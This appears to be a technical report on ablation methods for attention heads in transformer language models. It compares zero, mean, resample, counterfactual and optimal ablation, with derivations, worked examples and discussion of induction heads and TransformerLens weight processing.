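"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses pattern-preserving ablation for its main results on small models, with and without MLPs, and reports full ablation in an appendix. It mainly measures in-context learning, the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, rather than average loss. The measure is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. In all but the one-layer models, the loss is about 0.4 nats lower at the later token after an abrupt transition early in training, when induction heads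 form.

In small attention-only models, ablating induction heads greatly reduced this advantage, and almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from them. Ablating most other heads increased it. Suppose zeroing a head raises the loss by 0.2 nats at the 50th token and by 0.1 at the 500th. The model is worse at both, but the gap between the two losses has grown by 0.1. Olsson and colleagues think this happens because some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of language and from repetition in the text. When ablation damages the general knowledge, using repetition lowers the loss on those tokens by more.

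They also compared each ablation with the transition itself. They recorded how the loss on 10,000 individual tokens changed across the transition, then checked whether ablating a head changed those losses in the same direction or the opposite one. Ablating an induction head tended to reverse the transition. A few heads didn't fit the pattern:

- In the six-layer attention-only model, one head that was not an induction head had a similar effect.
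- In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from ablating the others.

Olsson and colleagues do not know what either head does.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong for small attention-only models but only moderate for small models with MLPs. In an attention-only model, the path that bypasses every head depends only on the current token, so in-context learning has to come from the heads, and their contributions nearly add up when attention patterns are held fixed. An MLP can break this near-additivity. Removing a head may shift an MLP's typical input and disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP may also rely on two heads but work well enough with either one, so removing one at a time would make both look less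 important than they are.

Fixing the attention patterns also means that a previous-token head's score excludes its effect on where an induction head attends. There is good evidence that induction heads write the information behind in-context learning, but a low score for a previous-token head doesn't show that the model would perform well without it.

The two kinds of ablation may still agree for most heads. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) tried both in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* and report similar results, but they publish only the pattern-preserving results and no figures for the comparison. They ablated heads one at a time in models with one to 24 layers and measured how well each model's predictions matched human reading times, not how well it predicted text.

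Their finding is therefore limited evidence about ablation scores based on loss. In a one-layer model the two methods give identical results, since there are no later heads whose attention could change. In deeper models, the results could be similar for most heads and very different for a few. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their two-layer model didn't interact much with heads in the other layer. A previous-token head is an exception, and someone who saw similar results overall could easily miss a difference as large as the one in the worked example.

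### How much a head matters and what it does

Even the full ablation score depends on the texts. If only one position in ten had a useful earlier match, the two heads in the worked example would have average scores of 0.39 and 0.37 nats, although their computation would be the same.

The ablation score also doesn't identify what the head computes. A head with a score of 0.4 nats might copy names, track punctuation or affect where another head attends. Researchers often begin to distinguish these cases by looking at where the head attends. For induction heads, a common measure is the prefix-matching score, which is computed on a random sequence repeated twice. If the sequence is 50 tokens long, an induction head should attend 49 positions back from each token in the second copy. The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight on that position, so it is close to 1 for a head that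 does this consistently. *Induction Mosaic* maps a measure of this kind for every head in about 40 open models.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool for examining attention heads across a broad range of data. It uses a version of the induction score for ordinary text, which is the average attention weight from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Using ordinary text shows whether a head attends this way on the kind of data the model usually sees.

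Both measures work without an ablation, but neither shows whether the head's attention changes the prediction. A head can attend strongly to a token and write only a small vector, or write one that makes the token less likely. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. These heads attend like induction heads but lower the relative logit of the token they attend to.

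Both measures also miss looser kinds of matching, such as rhyme. Luger and colleagues describe a head that matches rhymes in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model than those in most ablation studies. At the end of "gleam", the head attends to the line break that followed "dream" and predicts another line break. This resembles induction, but the induction score doesn't count it because the earlier text contains no literal match.

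A single head can also do several unrelated things. Another head in the same model attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, between the parts of a long word, and from one line break to an earlier one. Zeroing it on general text would give one score for all three behaviours. That score would depend more on line breaks if the text were a set of poems, and more on years if it were a history book. Examining examples closely may still not show exactly what the head does with years. Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986.

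Measures of attention share a problem with ablation scores, in that one head's result can depend on another head's work. The induction head in the worked example puts 0.95 of its attention on the right token only because of the previous-token head. Luger and colleagues found a less obvious case in a text about a trip to Zambia. At the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", a head attended strongly to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, and the later head tends to attend to places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

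Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether ablating heads with high prefix-matching scores had large effects on a model's fit to human reading times. In one six-layer model, the correlation across its 48 heads was 0.7 on one set of reading data. But the relationship was inconsistent across models, stages of training and datasets. It was mostly negative in their small GPT-2 models and mostly positive in the public Pythia models, and none of the correlations remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Prefix-matching scores could still be more closely related to ablation effects on loss, which these correlations didn't measure.

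## Why can zeroing a head differ from replacing it with its mean?

Some of what a head writes may be the same on every text. Zero ablation removes that constant part along with everything else, whereas mean ablation leaves it in place, so the two methods can give the same head very different scores. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output into the two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

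Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference distribution, and $\delta(x)$ is the difference between that average and the head's output on input $x$. By definition, $\delta$ averages to zero. Only $\delta(x)$ can carry information about the text, because $\mu$ is the same whatever the text contains. (Park and colleagues define a separate average for each token position, in which case $\mu$ can also vary with position.)

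If $x'$ is another randomly drawn input, the three main methods change the residual stream as follows:

| Method | What replaces the head's output | Change to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | $-\mu - \delta(x)$ |
| Mean ablation | $\mu$ | $-\delta(x)$ |
| Resample ablation | $\mu + \delta(x')$ | $\delta(x') - \delta(x)$ |

Only zero ablation touches $\mu$.

### How much each part costs to remove

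A short derivation, original to this report, gives the size of the gap, but it holds only for small changes.

Let $c$ be the change to the head's output, and measure the damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions, as Li and Janson do. The divergence has its minimum at $c = 0$, so it has no linear term there. For small changes it is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^\top H c$$

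The matrix $H$ is the curvature. It measures how strongly the predictions respond to a change in each direction, including the responses of later components. Assume that $H$ is the same for every text, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $\delta$. The average of $\delta^\top H \delta$ is then $\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average costs are:

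$$\text{zero: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^\top H\mu + \operatorname{tr} H\Sigma\big) \qquad \text{mean: } \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr} H\Sigma \qquad \text{resample: } \operatorname{tr} H\Sigma$$

For zero ablation, the cross term between the mean $\mu$ and the deviation $\delta$ disappears because $\delta$ averages to zero. Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation because it removes one random deviation and adds an independent one, and their variances add.

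The gap between zero and mean ablation is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^\top H\mu$. It is never negative, and it quadruples if $\mu$ doubles. It is large only if the predictions are sensitive to changes in the direction of $\mu$, so removing a head's constant vector can have little effect even if the vector is long.

As an example, two heads each write a single number, with $H = 0.2$ for both. Head A's output has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while head B's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

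| Method | Cost for head A (nats) | Cost for head B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0.925 | 0.1 |
| Mean ablation | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Resample ablation | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Head A's score is nine times head B's under zero ablation, but only a quarter of head B's under mean ablation. Head A writes nearly the same number on every text, and almost all of its zero-ablation score comes from that constant. Its mean is 3, but any mean above 0.87 would be enough for zero ablation to rank it first.

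Under these assumptions, resampling always ranks the heads in the same order as mean ablation, because each head's resampling score is exactly twice its mean-ablation score. If the two methods rank real heads differently, either the changes must be too large for the approximation or the curvature must vary from text to text.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The usual ablation score, which uses the true next tokens, can also have a linear term, because the intact model isn't at the minimum of that loss for every text. But the linear term for the constant part should be small in a well-trained model. Each of GPT-2's attention layers has a bias that adds the same vector at every position. If adding or subtracting a little of $\mu$ everywhere lowered the training loss, training could have made that change through the bias.

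On text similar to the training data, the gap should therefore still be about $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu^\top H\mu$, with $H$ now the average curvature of the loss. The argument doesn't cover task prompts that differ from the training data, where the linear term can have either sign and zero ablation may score lower than mean ablation.

Large changes are a more serious problem for the formula. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the first a probability of about 72%, and the head's output adds directly to the first token's logit. The curvature is then 0.2, as for heads A and B. The formula gives a divergence of 0.9 nats for changing the logit by 3 in either direction. The exact divergence is 1.01 nats if the logit falls by 3 and 0.52 if it rises by 3. The formula is accurate enough to explain why the rankings differ, but not to predict a real head's score.

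### How often outputs centre on zero

The choice between zero and mean ablation would hardly matter if most heads resembled head B. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted the values of individual entries in the heads' short vectors, before the output projection. Most entries were distributed roughly symmetrically around zero. A minority were not, including one whose distribution had two peaks, both away from zero.

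They then ablated randomly chosen entries in several models. In Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, ablating half of the entries raised the loss from 1.89 nats to 2.43 with mean ablation and 2.49 with zero ablation. The small gap fits the finding that most entries centre on zero, but it is weak evidence about particular heads, because a random selection mixes entries from every head and a few heads with large constant outputs would barely affect the gap.

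A head can also have a large $\mu$ when each entry's mean is small compared with its standard deviation. Suppose that each of a head's 64 entries varies independently with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 1. The means form a vector of length $\sqrt{64} \times 0.375 = 3$, while the standard deviation along that vector's direction is still only 1. If the later components are sensitive mainly to that direction, the head behaves much like head A.

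Pochinkov and colleagues also tried resampling, which raised the loss to between 4.52 and 5.88 nats. This increase is about five to seven times the increase from mean ablation, whereas the derivation gives a factor of two. Their replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model, so their distribution differed from that of the original values. Ablating half of a model's attention entries is also a large change.

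### Value biases

One source of a constant output is a bias in the head itself. The formula for a head's output given earlier left out biases, but many models, including GPT-2, add a fixed vector $b_V$ to every value vector. The output at position $i$ is then

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O \;+\; b_V W_O$$

The attention weights sum to 1, so the value bias adds the same vector, $b_V W_O$, to the head's output at every position of every text, regardless of where the head attends.

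OpenAI used these biases for GPT-2's queries, keys and values, but modern language models usually leave them out, according to a textbook quoted in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32d* (Thomas, 2026). The problem is therefore most relevant to older models such as GPT-2 small, which is one of the most popular models for ablation experiments.

A head can have the equivalent of a value bias even if the model has no value biases. Layer normalization usually ends by adding a learned vector, $b_{LN}$, to the rescaled stream. The head's value matrix multiplies that vector too, which adds $b_{LN} W_V W_O$ to the head's output at every position. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* accounts for this when it simplifies a model's weights. If the model has no value biases, as in GPT-Neo, the module creates them to hold the contribution from layer normalization.

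### Heads that rest on the first token

Attention can also produce a nearly constant output, because many heads attend mostly to the first position when no other position has useful information. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. If every text starts with the same special token, a head that gives that position 95% of its attention writes almost the same vector each time.

That vector may be large or small. If it is small, as Elhage and colleagues report is typical for default tokens, zeroing the head does little harm. An attention pattern shows only that the output is nearly constant, so finding its size requires measuring $\mu$ directly.

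Zero ablation can give a misleading score to a head that writes a large constant output while resting. Suppose a head rests on 19 out of 20 tokens, writing 3 each time, and on the twentieth attends to something useful and writes 5. Its mean is 3.1 and its standard deviation is 0.44. With $H = 0.2$, zero ablation raises the loss by 0.98 nats, about 50 times the 0.019 nats from mean ablation. Nearly all of the zero-ablation score comes from what the head writes while resting. The mean-ablation score comes from the useful work, but it is low because that work is rare.

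It can be hard to identify a constant output from one kind of ablation. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer model with eight heads per layer to continue sequences of vectors. Each vector is a multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector, and the model has to work out both the multiple and the fixed vector from the sequence. The heads in the middle layer had almost no direct effect on the predictions. Replacing their outputs with averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They conclude that these outputs depend little on the input and that the heads effectively act as a bias.

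The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion. Both errors are rounded to one digit, so the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to a factor of five. Even a negligible increase would show only that $\delta$ doesn't matter. To show that the heads supply a useful bias, Bhargav and Gu would also need to zero them and find that the error rises. They report no such result, and if zeroing had no effect either, the heads would be useless on this task.

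Their other evidence is that the value and output matrices of one middle-layer head seem to write mostly in a single direction, but a head can do that and still vary how much it writes. Most of the middle-layer heads also attend to the second vector in the sequence, which differs from one sequence to the next, so the constant part of their output can't come from attending to an identical token.

### How software can change the zero point

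The contribution of a value bias doesn't have to count as part of the head's output. Each attention layer's bias, $b_O$, also adds a constant at every position, so a researcher can move the value biases into it without changing any of the model's predictions:

$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_h b_V^h W_O^h, \qquad b_V^h = 0$$

*transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* does this by default when it loads a model. Its documentation argues that a value bias "has nothing to do with the head" and makes the head's output harder to interpret.

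Moving the biases changes the result of zero ablation but not the intact model. Zeroing head $h$ with the original weights removes $b_V^h W_O^h$ along with the rest of the head's output, whereas that vector stays in the residual stream if the biases have been moved to the layer. The same head in the same model can therefore get two different scores on the same text.

Suppose that head A's constant 3 comes entirely from a value bias. With the original weights, zeroing the head raises the loss by 0.925 nats. If we move the bias to the layer, the head's own output averages zero, and zeroing it raises the loss by only 0.025 nats, a quarter of the increase from zeroing head B. The move reverses the ranking of the two heads without changing any of the intact model's predictions.

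Mean ablation gives the same result with either set of weights. If the head's output includes the bias, so does its mean, and if the bias belongs to the layer, the ablation leaves it there. Resample and counterfactual ablation also give the same result, because any bias they remove with the head's output is also in the replacement. So does optimal ablation, because the optimized constant can compensate for any shift.

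The difference can now arise within a single library, TransformerLens. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a new way of loading models that keeps the original weights by default. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old behaviour. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists `fold_value_biases`, which moves the biases, as on by default in that mode. Adding `no_processing=True` keeps the old hook names but leaves the weights unchanged.

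Someone who reruns an old sweep of GPT-2 small can therefore get different zero-ablation scores without changing the ablation code. The compatibility page describes moving the biases as leaving the numerics the same, which is true of the intact model but not of a zero-ablated one. TransformerLens' migration guide advises users to turn on compatibility mode if their analysis depends on the old processing, as zero ablation does.

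Moving the biases makes zero ablation less disruptive for some heads and more disruptive for others. Suppose a head writes almost nothing because the value bias and the rest of the value vector at the first position cancel out, as 3 and −3 would. With the original weights, zeroing the head changes almost nothing. Once the 3 has moved to the layer's bias, the head's own output is −3, so zeroing the head removes the −3 and leaves the 3 in the residual stream.

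A researcher could go further and move all of $\mu$ into the layer's bias, including any part that comes from the head resting its attention on the first token, by subtracting each head's average result from $b_V$ and adding the corresponding vector to $b_O$. The model would make the same predictions, but every head's output would average zero. Zeroing a head in this version of the model is the same as mean ablation in the original. The zero point is therefore partly a convention, and a zero-ablation score is reproducible only if the researcher reports how they processed the weights.

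### Why removing a head rescales everything else

Zeroing a head can change the scale of everything else in the residual stream, even if no later component uses the head's output. This happens because layer normalization subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and then divides by their standard deviation, which is proportional to the length of the centered vector. Suppose that, after centering, the head contributes a vector of length 3 and the rest of the stream is a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. Their sum has length $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$. Dividing by the total length gives the rest of the stream a length of 4/5 with the head present and 1 with the head zeroed, so zeroing the head scales everything else up by 25%.

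If this happens at the final normalization, every logit grows by 25%, leaving aside any learned shift. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the model becomes more confident. Suppose the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and these match how often each token comes next. Scaling up the logits changes the predictions to 94% and 6%, and the average loss rises from 0.325 to 0.337 nats. The head would get a score of 0.012 nats without contributing anything to the choice between the tokens. If the intact model had been underconfident, the same rescaling could have lowered the loss.

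The effect depends on the size of the head's output relative to the rest of the stream, and on its direction. A vector of length 3 at right angles to a stream of length 40 changes the scale by only 0.3%. If a head's output partly cancels the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream longer, so normalization scales everything else down. In GPT-2 small, the output of a first-layer head affects 24 normalizations: the one before its own layer's MLP, two in each of the next eleven layers, and the final one. A last-layer head affects only two. The rescaling can also offset some of the damage from an ablation, which makes it one form of self-repair.

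Mean ablation avoids this problem only for the constant part of a head's output. The average squared length of the output is $|\mu|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. Zeroing removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. If the head in the example writes the same vector of length 3 on every text, mean ablation leaves the total length at 5. If it instead writes vectors of length 3 in directions that cancel on average, its mean is zero, and mean ablation causes the same 25% rescaling as zero ablation.

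A researcher can measure the effect of the rescaling by ablating the head while keeping every normalization's divisor at its value from the intact run, a method Nanda describes. The difference between this score and the ordinary ablation score is the part that comes from the change of scale.

### The off-distribution objection

Many researchers object to zero ablation because it gives later components inputs unlike any they processed during training. Nanda's example is a value that always lies between 100 and 102. The value carries almost no information about the input, but setting it to zero "may break everything on all tasks". The resulting rise in loss would reflect how later components respond to an abnormal input, not what the head normally does.

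Pochinkov and colleagues describe the same problem by separating two sources of damage. Ablation removes the information that a component supplies, and it adds noise by pushing the model's activations away from their usual values. In their account, the loss of information is the same for any constant replacement, since no constant can carry information about the text, but the noise depends on the constant. They therefore propose peak ablation, which replaces each entry with its most common value. When they ablated half of the entries in Mistral 7B, peak ablation did slightly less damage than mean ablation (a loss of 2.35 nats, compared with 2.43).

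For head A, zero is six standard deviations from the mean, so the head would almost never output it. But later components read the whole residual stream, not just the head's output. If other heads and MLPs write in the same direction and make the stream vary by 10, removing a constant 3 leaves it well within its usual range. But if nothing else writes in that direction, every later component receives an input outside the usual range. Comparing zero with the head's usual output is therefore only a first check, and it is better to compare the ablated stream with the normal stream in the directions that later components use.

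Mean ablation can also produce unusual activations. Nanda points out that if a head's outputs lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no real output falls. The objection about abnormal inputs therefore applies to both methods, but especially to zero ablation, because it shifts the stream by $-\mu$ on every text.

Training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, might make a model less sensitive to zeroed activations. Nanda warns that this robustness may make ablation results unreliable. But dropout usually removes scattered values, while zeroing a head removes everything it writes at every position, so a model can be robust to dropout and still depend heavily on a head's constant output.

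### When removing the constant answers a real question

The constant part of a head's output may be useful to the model. A fixed vector can raise the logits of common words such as "the" on every prediction, or keep neurons in a later MLP just below their activation threshold. If the model relies on the head for that vector, the increase in loss when the vector is removed is a real effect of removing the head. Mean ablation can't measure this effect because it keeps the vector.

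The two ablations differ partly in what they count as the head's contribution. A researcher who wants to know what the head *computes from the text* has good reason to leave its mean output $\mu$ in place, because $\mu$ is constant and the layer's bias, or any other source, could supply the same vector without attention. Zero ablation removes $\mu$ as well, so it is appropriate for measuring how much the network, as it stands, depends on everything the head writes.

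After permanently removing a head, the person pruning the model can still add $\mu$ to the layer's bias, which requires no extra computation when the model runs. The zero-ablation score therefore overstates the damage that pruning has to cause, at least when $\mu$ is the same at every position.

Park and colleagues chose zero ablation to see what happens when a group of heads is "completely turned off". They accept that mean ablation is often better in controlled experiments, but argue that a good reference distribution is hard to build for open-ended mathematics problems, which vary in length, content and stage of reasoning. They treat a large drop in performance after zeroing as evidence that the model's performance depends on the heads when nothing replaces them, and don't claim that it measures the heads' normal effect.

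They also had a practical reason. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, they replaced the outputs of two groups of five heads with their means. One group came from heads that became active during reasoning training, and the other from heads already active in the base model. Performance on a set of math competition problems fell from about 60% to about 50% for both groups, so mean ablation barely distinguished them.

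Weak separation can be the right result, however, if the variation in both groups' outputs matters equally. In the main experiment, which used zero ablation, performance on the same competition problems fell from 66.2% to 59.0% without the reasoning heads and to 53.0% without the base-model heads. The groups are further apart here, but the difference could come from their constant outputs, so it doesn't show that zero ablation is more accurate.

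The most extreme result has the same ambiguity. Park and colleagues also zeroed a group of heads they had identified with trivia questions, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell to zero on all four of their mathematics and science tests. These heads may do something essential for any kind of text, or they may write large constants that later layers depend on, as in Nanda's example of a value that stays near 100. Replacing the same heads with their means would help separate these explanations. If performance recovered, the constants would account for most of the damage.

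## What do the alternatives to zeroing measure, and what are their own faults?

Switching from zero ablation to mean or resample ablation takes one line of code. In the sweep shown earlier, one of the last three lines below replaces the line that writes zeros:

```python
h = z[:, :, head, :]                      # text, position, entry
z[:, :, head, :] = h.mean(dim=(0, 1))     # one mean for all positions
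z[:, :, head, :] = h.mean(dim=0)          # one mean per position
z[:, :, head, :] = h.roll(1, dims=0)      # output on another text
```

All three take the replacement from the batch of texts the model is already processing. This works because ablating a head doesn't change that head's input, so `h` still holds the intact model's values. The batch serves as the reference distribution, and choosing it well is much harder than writing the code.

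### Mean ablation and the choice of average

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used mean ablation to study how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this task, which they call indirect object identification, to 26 heads that form a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. They rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, later components might rely on a head's average output as a bias, and zeroing had given them noisy results. They wanted to remove the information about *which* name comes next but keep the information that a name comes next. A mean can do that if every sentence it is taken over calls for a name.

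Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as the task's sentences but with three different names, so that no name repeats and there is no single right answer. They didn't use the task's own sentences because each one contains a name that appears twice, and the model uses the repetition to rule that name out. An average over those sentences would still carry the signal that a name has repeated.

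To see how much this matters, suppose a simplified head writes 1 at any token that has appeared earlier in the text and 0 everywhere else, so it writes 1 at the second "John". Suppose also that 30% of tokens in general text are repeats, and that the damage grows with the square of the change in the head's output.

| Reference distribution | Mean at that position | Change to the output | Relative damage |
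|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own sentences | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General text | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.49 |
| Sentences with three different names | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The same head on the same prompts looks useless in the first row and essential in the last. The general-text mean is also a value this head never outputs, like the centre of the circle in Nanda's example.

Mean ablation also requires choosing which positions to average over. Wang and colleagues calculated a separate mean for each position within each of their 15 sentence templates, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a name in another. General text has no templates, so the choice is between one mean for all positions and one mean per position. Separate means preserve whatever the head writes about position, but each is calculated from less data. With 100 texts of 1,000 tokens, each per-position mean averages only 100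 vectors, compared with 100,000 for the overall mean.

Small samples can distort the result. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) ablated everything outside the circuit of Wang and colleagues and measured what fraction of the logit difference between the two names remained. That fraction rose steadily as they averaged over more three-name sentences. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

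The small-change approximation from the previous section gives a rough idea of the error for a single head. A mean estimated from $n$ independent inputs has a random error with covariance $\Sigma/n$, which adds to the variation that the ablation removes:

$$\text{cost with } n \text{ inputs} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\operatorname{tr} H\Sigma$$

With $n = 1$ this is the score from resample ablation, and as $n$ grows it approaches the score from mean ablation. With seven inputs the score is 14% higher than with the exact mean, and with 100 inputs it is 1% higher. The error may be worse when a researcher ablates many heads at once using the same seven sentences, because the errors in all those heads are then biased toward the same few names.

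### Resample ablation and causal scrubbing

Resample ablation became popular through causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations of how a model works. The researcher states which parts of the computation matter for some behaviour, then replaces the activations of all the other parts with those from randomly chosen inputs. If the explanation is right, the average loss should barely change.

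The Redwood group tried this on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, and scored only predictions after tokens where induction tends to help. Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then tested the textbook account, in which a previous-token head supplies the keys and the token embeddings supply everything else. When they resampled all the inputs that this account leaves out, the model kept only 35% of the 0.053 difference. Under more detailed accounts, which let the induction heads use other first-layer heads and more of the recent tokens, it kept up to 91%. A single score for an induction head could not have shown that the textbook account was incomplete.

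In these experiments, each text had one fixed partner text that supplied all its replacement activations, which reduces noise when comparing results. Using the same partner texts for every head in a sweep helps in the same way, because differences between heads then don't come from random differences in the choice of partners.

*Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons for preferring resampling to a constant. One is that a constant can shift the model's answers in a fixed direction, while random replacements do not. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model predicts a number and gives larger answers when one module is held at its mean, even though the module is unimportant for the data in question. If the model already guesses too high on that data, mean ablation worsens its performance and makes the module look useful, but if the model guesses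 too low, mean ablation improves its performance and makes the module look harmful.

Another example from Chan and colleagues is more debatable. A model trained with dropout normally uses modules M1 and M2, but when dropout sets M2 to zero, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Suppose M2's mean is also zero. Zero and mean ablation then both trigger the switch to M3, so M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling doesn't trigger the switch, and performance falls considerably. They count this in favour of resampling, because M2 does matter when the model runs normally. But the model can clearly do almost as well without M2's information. Resampling does more damage because the model still uses M2's output, which now comes from the wrong input.

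The main weakness of resample ablation is that each replacement, though a vector the head really produces, may conflict with everything else in the residual stream. Suppose a model must predict which of three equally common sports an athlete plays, and its only information comes from one head, which adds 5 to the logit of the right sport.

| Replacement for the head's output | Average loss (nats) | Ablation score |
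|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | – |
| Zero, or the mean | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Output for a random athlete | 3.35 | 3.33 |
| Output for an athlete in another sport | 5.01 | 5.00 |

With zero or the mean as the replacement, the model gives each sport a probability of one third. A random athlete plays the right sport a third of the time, but otherwise the replacement makes the model give a high probability to a wrong sport. All three replacements remove the information about the original athlete, but their scores differ by almost a factor of five.

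For some heads, resampling can never give a lower score than mean ablation. A last-layer head in an attention-only model affects the logits linearly, if the final normalization keeps its original divisor. Cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits, so Jensen's inequality applies to the replacement output $a'$:

$$L\big(\mathbb{E}[a']\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[L(a')\big]$$

The left side is the loss when the head's output is replaced by its mean, and the right side is the average loss over random replacements. A head in an earlier layer affects the loss through nonlinear components, so either mean ablation or random replacement can give it the higher score.

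### Counterfactual ablation and matched prompts

Counterfactual ablation controls what the replacement changes. The researcher writes a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, runs the model on both, and inserts the head's output from the second prompt into the run on the first. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend matched prompts over zero and mean ablation for this reason. ("Activation patching" is a general name for copying activations from one run into another.) With "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" as the original, they show how different changes test for different information:

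| Names in the second prompt | What the comparison tests for |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, and where it stands |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not where it stands |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name has repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Anything that depends on the names |

A head that records only the position of the right name could score highly in the first row and zero in the second. A low score therefore means only that the head doesn't carry the information that changed. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Exchanging activations between these prompts finds the components that distinguish the two people, but misses those that make the model answer with a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country.

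Matched prompts are hard to write for anything but simple tasks. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond. Li and Janson point out that successful pairs usually share all but a few tokens, that each new task needs its own scheme, and that some tasks may not allow one. On a page of ordinary web text, the model makes hundreds of predictions that depend on grammar, facts, repetition and style, and no single edit removes the information behind all of them. A sweep on general text therefore can't use counterfactual ablation in any straightforward way.

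Even a good pair of prompts can distort the score in either direction. The two prompts share most of their words, so the replacement may still contain information that helps with the original prompt, making the head look less important. The replacement also carries a wrong answer, as in the last row of the athlete example, and this makes the head look more important.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson developed optimal ablation to avoid inserting misleading information. They start from a specific question: how well could the model have done on the task without this component? They require the replacement to be independent of the input, so that it can't carry any information about the text, and then choose the constant that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $M(x, a)$ is its prediction with the head's output set to $a$, then

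$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are.

No other input-independent replacement can have a lower expected score, and the proof takes only a few steps. Let $A$ be the replacement, which may be random but doesn't depend on $x$. For any particular value $a$ that it takes, the expected damage is $g(a)$, so its overall expected damage is $\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$. An average can't be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, and $g$ is never below $g(a^*)$. Therefore

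$$g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_A\big[g(A)\big]$$

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation are special cases of $A$. Counterfactual ablation is not, because its replacement depends on the prompt. Using a separate mean for each template is not a special case either, because the choice of mean reveals the prompt's template. A separate mean for each position could also beat a single optimal constant, so a fair comparison would fit an optimal constant for each position.

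Li and Janson use the result to separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that the head normally supplies. Spoofing is the damage from what the replacement inserts, which can make the model process the text as a different text or put it into a state that no training text produced. All input-independent replacements delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the optimal score to spoofing. In the athlete example, deletion accounts for 1.09 nats of the resample score and spoofing for the remaining 2.24.

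"Spoofing" covers more than its everyday meaning suggests. Head A in the previous section writes a nearly constant 3, and zeroing it raises the loss by 0.9 nats more than replacing it with its mean does. By Li and Janson's definition, that extra increase is spoofing, although zeroing the head only removes a constant that later components depend on.

The optimal constant is often not the mean. If $H_x$ is the curvature for text $x$, minimizing the small-change approximation gives

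$$a^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[H_x]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[H_x\, a(x)\big]$$

The optimal constant $a^*$ is an average of the head's outputs that gives more weight to texts where the output matters more. If the curvature is the same everywhere, $a^*$ equals the mean. Take the head from the previous section, which writes 3 while resting on 19 tokens out of 20 and writes 5 on the other. Suppose the curvature is 0.1 on the resting tokens and 2 on the other. The mean output is 3.1, but $a^*$ is about 4.03. Mean ablation raises the loss by 0.181 nats and optimal ablation by 0.097, so almost half of the mean-ablation score comes from using the mean instead of the optimal constant.

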